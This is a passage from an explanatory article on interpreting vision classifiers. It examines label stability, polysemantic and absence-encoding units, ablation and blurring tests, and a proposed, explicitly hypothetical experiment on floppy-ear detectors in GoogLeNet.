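| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% |

In ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect gave a different label about a third of the time. Some of these changes may be harmless, such as a switch between near-synonyms. Neither method was more stable in every network, so a researcher cannot assume a method that works well on one network will be reliable on another.

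Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of labels instead of one. Their method adds labels in order of frequency until the set covers a chosen share of the 100 runs. In ResNet-50, covering 90% of the runs took 3.11 labels on average for CLIP-Dissect and 2.08 for Network Dissection. They also prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label. The bound holds if the right label is on the candidate list and fits the unit better than every other label by some margin, so it would not apply to a floppy-ear unit if the list had no label for floppy ears.

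The paper's formulas also show why rare concepts are hard to label. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 labels using $n$ images and measures how often a unit and a label agree. With 95% probability, every estimate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2 \times 1000 / 0.05)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, this is about 0.01. But if the measure is the share of images with the concept on which the unit is active, only those images count towards $n$. A trait found in a single breed appears in about 50 validation images, and the margin of error grows to 0.33.

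A stable label can still be wrong, because a method may repeat the same mistake on every sample. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) check labels by generating new images. Their method, SIEVE, skips units without a clear preference, clusters each remaining unit's top 20 images and uses CLIP to propose two labels per cluster. An image generator then draws pictures of each label. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do.

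One unit in a ResNet-18 received the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Its activation rate was 0.26 for pictures of such beards and 0.98 for pictures of such coats, so only the coat label passed the test. Both labels came from the unit's most activating images, which shows that such images can suggest a wrong label.

For ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier method. However, the 86.3% excludes labels with below-average rates, which SIEVE discards in a verification step. Without this step the average was 72.9%, which is a fairer comparison with methods that keep all their labels. This is still higher than 57.9%, though leaving out units without a clear preference probably raised it.

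Dreyer and colleagues ran a similar test on 200 units of their ResNet-50, with 40 generated images per label. Scores ranged from 0 for the label whose images activated the unit least to 1 for the label whose images activated it most. SemanticLens labels averaged 0.75 when the candidates were ImageNet class names, but only 0.45 with a longer list that included parts, colours and textures. Random labels scored 0.06 with the first list and 0.09 with the second. Names for parts, such as ears, may therefore be less reliable than names for whole objects.

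Both tests check only whether pictures of a concept activate the unit. A unit that responded to any dog's head would pass the test for "floppy ear", because generated pictures of floppy ears would mostly show dogs. A researcher also has to test images without the concept, such as dogs with upright ears, and images with the concept in another setting, such as lop-eared rabbits.

This second check is important because many images lack the concept. Suppose a group is active on 90% of images with floppy ears and on 5% of all others, and floppy ears appear in 6% of images. The group is a good detector by some measures, but only 53% of the images that activate it contain floppy ears, and it is responding to something else in the rest.

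### Units that respond to several things

Polysemantic units are a serious problem for the claim that a group responds to one concept. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?*, nobody has found a shared feature that explains why one unit responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. Vogt's lecture slides on feature visualisation show that channel 55 in GoogLeNet's layer 4e is active for cats, foxes and cars. If such a unit raises the tiger cat logit on a photograph of a kitten beside a car, the contribution alone does not show whether the kitten or the car activated the unit.

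Such units may be common. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a 2013 study of vision networks found that individual neurons did not seem easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. This casts doubt on treating single neurons as the natural place to look for concepts.

One way to handle polysemantic units, which respond to several concepts, is to combine them. If one channel responds to cats and cars, and another to cats and foxes, a group that weights both is most active on cats. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) instead splits a polysemantic unit into purer features by tracing which earlier parts of the network activate it in each case. An activation caused by a cat's face would then count separately from one caused by a car.

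Google's more practical answer is that it can be useful to think of a feature as a detector even if it is not a flawless one. That is reasonable for exploring a network, but it is not enough to support a claim about where a concept is, because other things the unit detects may produce the effect that the researcher attributes to the concept.

### Units that respond when something is missing

A unit can also respond because something is absent. In a simple hypothetical case, a unit receives input from a fur detector and has a negative connection to an upright-ear detector. On furry animals its activation is

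$$a = \max(0,\; 2 - 3u)$$

where $u$ is 1 if upright ears are visible and 0 if they are not. The unit is active on Labradors and beagles and inactive on huskies. Its most activating images would show many floppy ears, and a researcher could easily name it a floppy-ear unit. But it would be just as active on a furry animal whose ears were out of the picture.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied units in ImageNet classifiers that encode the absence of a concept, which they define as units whose activation falls when the concept is added to an image. To find such concepts, they searched the validation images for the patches that activated each channel least. They then pasted these 48-by-48-pixel patches into a random corner of the 100 images that activated the channel most. For comparison, they also pasted in random patches and the patches that activated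 the channel most.

| Patch pasted in | Average activation, VGG19 | Average activation, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered the average activation by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50, far more than random patches did. The difference was statistically significant for all 512 channels in the last layer of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in a vision transformer.

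Hesse and colleagues' method makes these counts less surprising. They chose the patches for their low activations and measured channels before the ReLU, where values can be negative. Almost any channel has some patch that lowers its average more than a random patch does. The experiment shows that suppression is widespread, but not that thousands of channels exist to signal the absence of something recognisable.

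Suppressing a channel also affected the network's predictions less than it first seemed. Hesse and colleagues took the most important channel for each image and pasted its eight least activating patches along the image's border. The prediction changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing part of a German shepherd suppresses one channel and also adds evidence for German shepherds. When the researchers prevented any unit's activation from rising, the prediction changed for only 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression therefore influences predictions, but added evidence caused most of the changes in the first test.

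The examples suggest that this kind of suppression helps separate similar breeds. One channel important for Border collies responded to parts of Border collies and was suppressed by parts of Leonbergers, another breed. The researchers chose three of each channel's eight patches by hand to make the examples clearer, so the channels are probably less consistent than the pictures suggest.

#### Reading negative contributions

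Suppose the unit above adds 0.5 to the Labrador logit for each point of activation. Its activation is 2 on a photograph of a Labrador, so it contributes +1. On a photograph of a husky, which has upright ears, it is inactive and contributes 0. The unit therefore makes the husky photograph's Labrador logit 1 point lower relative to the Labrador photograph's, even though its contribution is not negative on either photograph.

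The negative contribution appears one layer earlier, in the upright-ear detector. Removing that detector on the husky photograph would reactivate the later unit and raise the Labrador logit by 1, so its ablation effect is −1. Activation times gradient would instead estimate a contribution of 0, because the later unit's ReLU has an input of 2 − 3 = −1, where its slope is zero.

A contribution can also be negative because of something missing. If a unit responds to fur without floppy ears and has a negative weight to the Labrador logit, it lowers that logit on a husky. It would also activate on a Labrador whose ears are hidden, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the husky that the unit detects upright ears. In the dog-and-cat photograph, the sixth group lowered the Labrador logit by an estimated 2.12. Its units may respond to parts of the kitten, or to fur with no dog's snout nearby.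 Pasting a snout into that part of the picture and checking whether the group's activation falls would help distinguish the two explanations.

Hesse and colleagues recommend computing contributions to a class on photographs of other classes as well. For example, photographs of huskies can show that upright ears lower the Labrador logit, which photographs of Labradors cannot show because Labradors don't have upright ears.

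### Whether the effect comes from the ears

Even a correctly named group may affect the logit for a reason other than the concept it is named after. Ji and colleagues removed a ResNet-50 unit that responds mainly to cats' eyes, and accuracy fell mostly for cats and their relatives. This supports the name, but removing a unit that responded to whole cat faces would probably have had the same result. Similarly, the control that shuffles an ablation's changes among other channels can show that the group's content matters, but not that this content is eyes or ears.

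A more direct test is to change the ears in the photograph and see whether the group's effect changes. Let $x$ be the original photograph and $x'$ the same photograph with the ears blurred. If $E_k(G; x)$ is the effect of removing group $G$ on logit $k$, the part that depends on the ears is

$$D_k = E_k(G; x) - E_k(G; x')$$

If removing the group lowers the Labrador logit by 2.0 on the original image and by 0.2 on the blurred version, $D_k$ is 1.8 and nearly all of the effect depends on the ears. If the drop on the blurred version is 1.9 instead, almost all of the effect comes from something other than the ears.

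Blurring the ears also alters the outline of the head and the activations of many other units. The researcher can blur an equal area elsewhere on the dog to measure how much blurring itself changes the group's effect. The researcher can also run the original photograph with only the group's activations copied from the blurred version. The rest of the layer stays the same, so the change in the logit comes from the group alone.

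### Breeds and new photographs

If a group provides evidence of floppy ears, it should raise the Labrador and beagle logits more than the Siberian husky logit. Researchers can check this with a single ablation. A match between the group's effects and the breeds' ears is still only a correlation, because floppy-eared breeds may share other traits, such as short coats, and breeds can differ in the backgrounds of their photographs. Dreyer and colleagues found a unit for a mop-like texture in a ResNet-50 that supported both "mop" and "Komondor", a breed with a corded white coat. A researcher who looked only at dog logits might have mistaken this unit for a Komondor detector. A more extensively trained ResNet-50 had a unit specific to Komondors.

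Comparing breeds with similar coats but different ears would reduce this problem, and blurring the ears would test directly whether they cause the shift. If the group raises the Labrador logit relative to the husky logit only while the ears are visible, coats and backgrounds probably don't explain the shift.

The result also has to hold for new photographs. Google's groups can't be tested this way because each applies to a single photograph, but researchers can test fixed mixtures of channels, such as CRAFT's, on photographs that weren't used to choose them. The result will vary even for a group that does represent floppy ears, because some photographs hide the ears and others may contain enough evidence for the class without them. The average and spread over many photographs are therefore more informative than a few striking examples.

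### One location or several

GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which is strong evidence that the concept of floppy ears isn't in a single location. A larger group of neurons could include them all, but the claim about location would be less specific, and the researcher would still have to show that the group includes every detector.

Units with similar names are not necessarily interchangeable. Dreyer and colleagues point out that zebra stripes and boarfish stripes are similar in meaning but may have very different functions in a network that tells the two animals apart. The same may be true of GoogLeNet's floppy-ear detectors, which respond to slightly different ears. One could be the main source of evidence for beagles' ears and another for spaniels'. Removing the detectors separately and together, and measuring the change in several breeds' logits, would show how far their roles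 overlap.

Another way to look for the information elsewhere in the layer is to remove the group and train a simple classifier to tell floppy ears from upright ones using the remaining activations. If the classifier succeeds, those activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it.

The claim also makes sense only within one layer. Information about the ears starts in the pixels and passes through every layer before it can affect the Labrador logit, so a group of neurons is almost certainly not the only place in the network that carries it. Researchers can test whether the group is the only place in layer 4d that does.

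For most purposes, the weaker claim that a group represents floppy ears is enough. Other groups can represent them too, just as two copies of a map both represent the same town.

### A proposed experiment

The experiment below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. It combines changes to the photograph with the removal of a group.

The closest precedent is *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026). Sharma made both kinds of change separately in a network that classifies aircraft. He or she used a sparse autoencoder to find 8,192 features in the last convolutional stage and chose eight that seemed to respond to parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and cockpits. Sharma tested each feature on the 50 image patches that activated it most.

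| Change | Fall in the correct class's logit | Same change to a random region or feature |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring the patch | 0.478 | 0.080 |
| Blurring the patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 1.074 |
| Removing the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 |

Blurring the larger of the image regions found using the features changed 22% of the predictions, while removing a feature changed none. Blurring removes everything the network could detect in a region, and a single feature carries only a small part of that information. In an experiment on floppy ears, the effect of blurring the ears should therefore not be attributed entirely to one group of neurons.

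The proposed experiment would use layer 4d of GoogLeNet and photographs of Labrador retrievers, beagles, tiger cats and lynxes:

1. Check every photograph by hand, since the tiger cat and lynx classes contain mislabelled animals. Mark the ears, and divide the photographs into one set for choosing the group and another for testing it.
2. Use only the first set to choose a fixed group of channels that respond to floppy ears. Before looking at the second set, write down the group, the outputs to measure and the smallest effect that would count.
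3. Make two altered versions of each test photograph, one with the ears blurred and one with an equal area blurred elsewhere on the animal.
4. Run all three versions with the group intact and with the group removed. Repeat the removals with many random groups that have the same number of channels and similar total activation.
5. Record the logits of the four classes and of Siberian husky.

The husky logit is necessary because both dogs in the four classes have floppy ears and both cats have upright ones, so a general dog group could separate them as well as a floppy-ear group could. Huskies are dogs with upright ears. The main output would therefore be the margin between the Labrador and husky logits on the Labrador photographs, and between the beagle and husky logits on the beagle photographs. The cat photographs would provide a further check, since a floppy-ear group should be nearly inactive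 on them and removing it should have little effect on the tiger cat and lynx logits.

The table shows two possible results for the Labrador photographs. Each figure is how much removing the group lowers the margin between Labrador and husky.

| Version of the photograph | Result that supports the claim | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Ears blurred | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Equal area blurred elsewhere | 1.7 | 1.7 |

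In the supporting result, blurring the ears removes 1.6 points of the group's effect, while blurring an equal area elsewhere removes only 0.1. Random groups should show no such difference. The claim that the group represents floppy ears would be refuted if the group had a clear effect on the original test photographs but blurring the ears reduced it no more than blurring the other area. If the group had no clear effect on the originals, the experiment would not support the claim that the group contributes to the margin.

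The same runs would test whether the group is the only place in layer 4d for this information. If it is, then with the group removed, blurring the ears should lower the margin no more than blurring another area does. If blurring the ears still lowers the margin more, other units in the layer must be passing on information about the ears, because no path in GoogLeNet bypasses the layer. The group would then not be the only place, even if it passed every other test.
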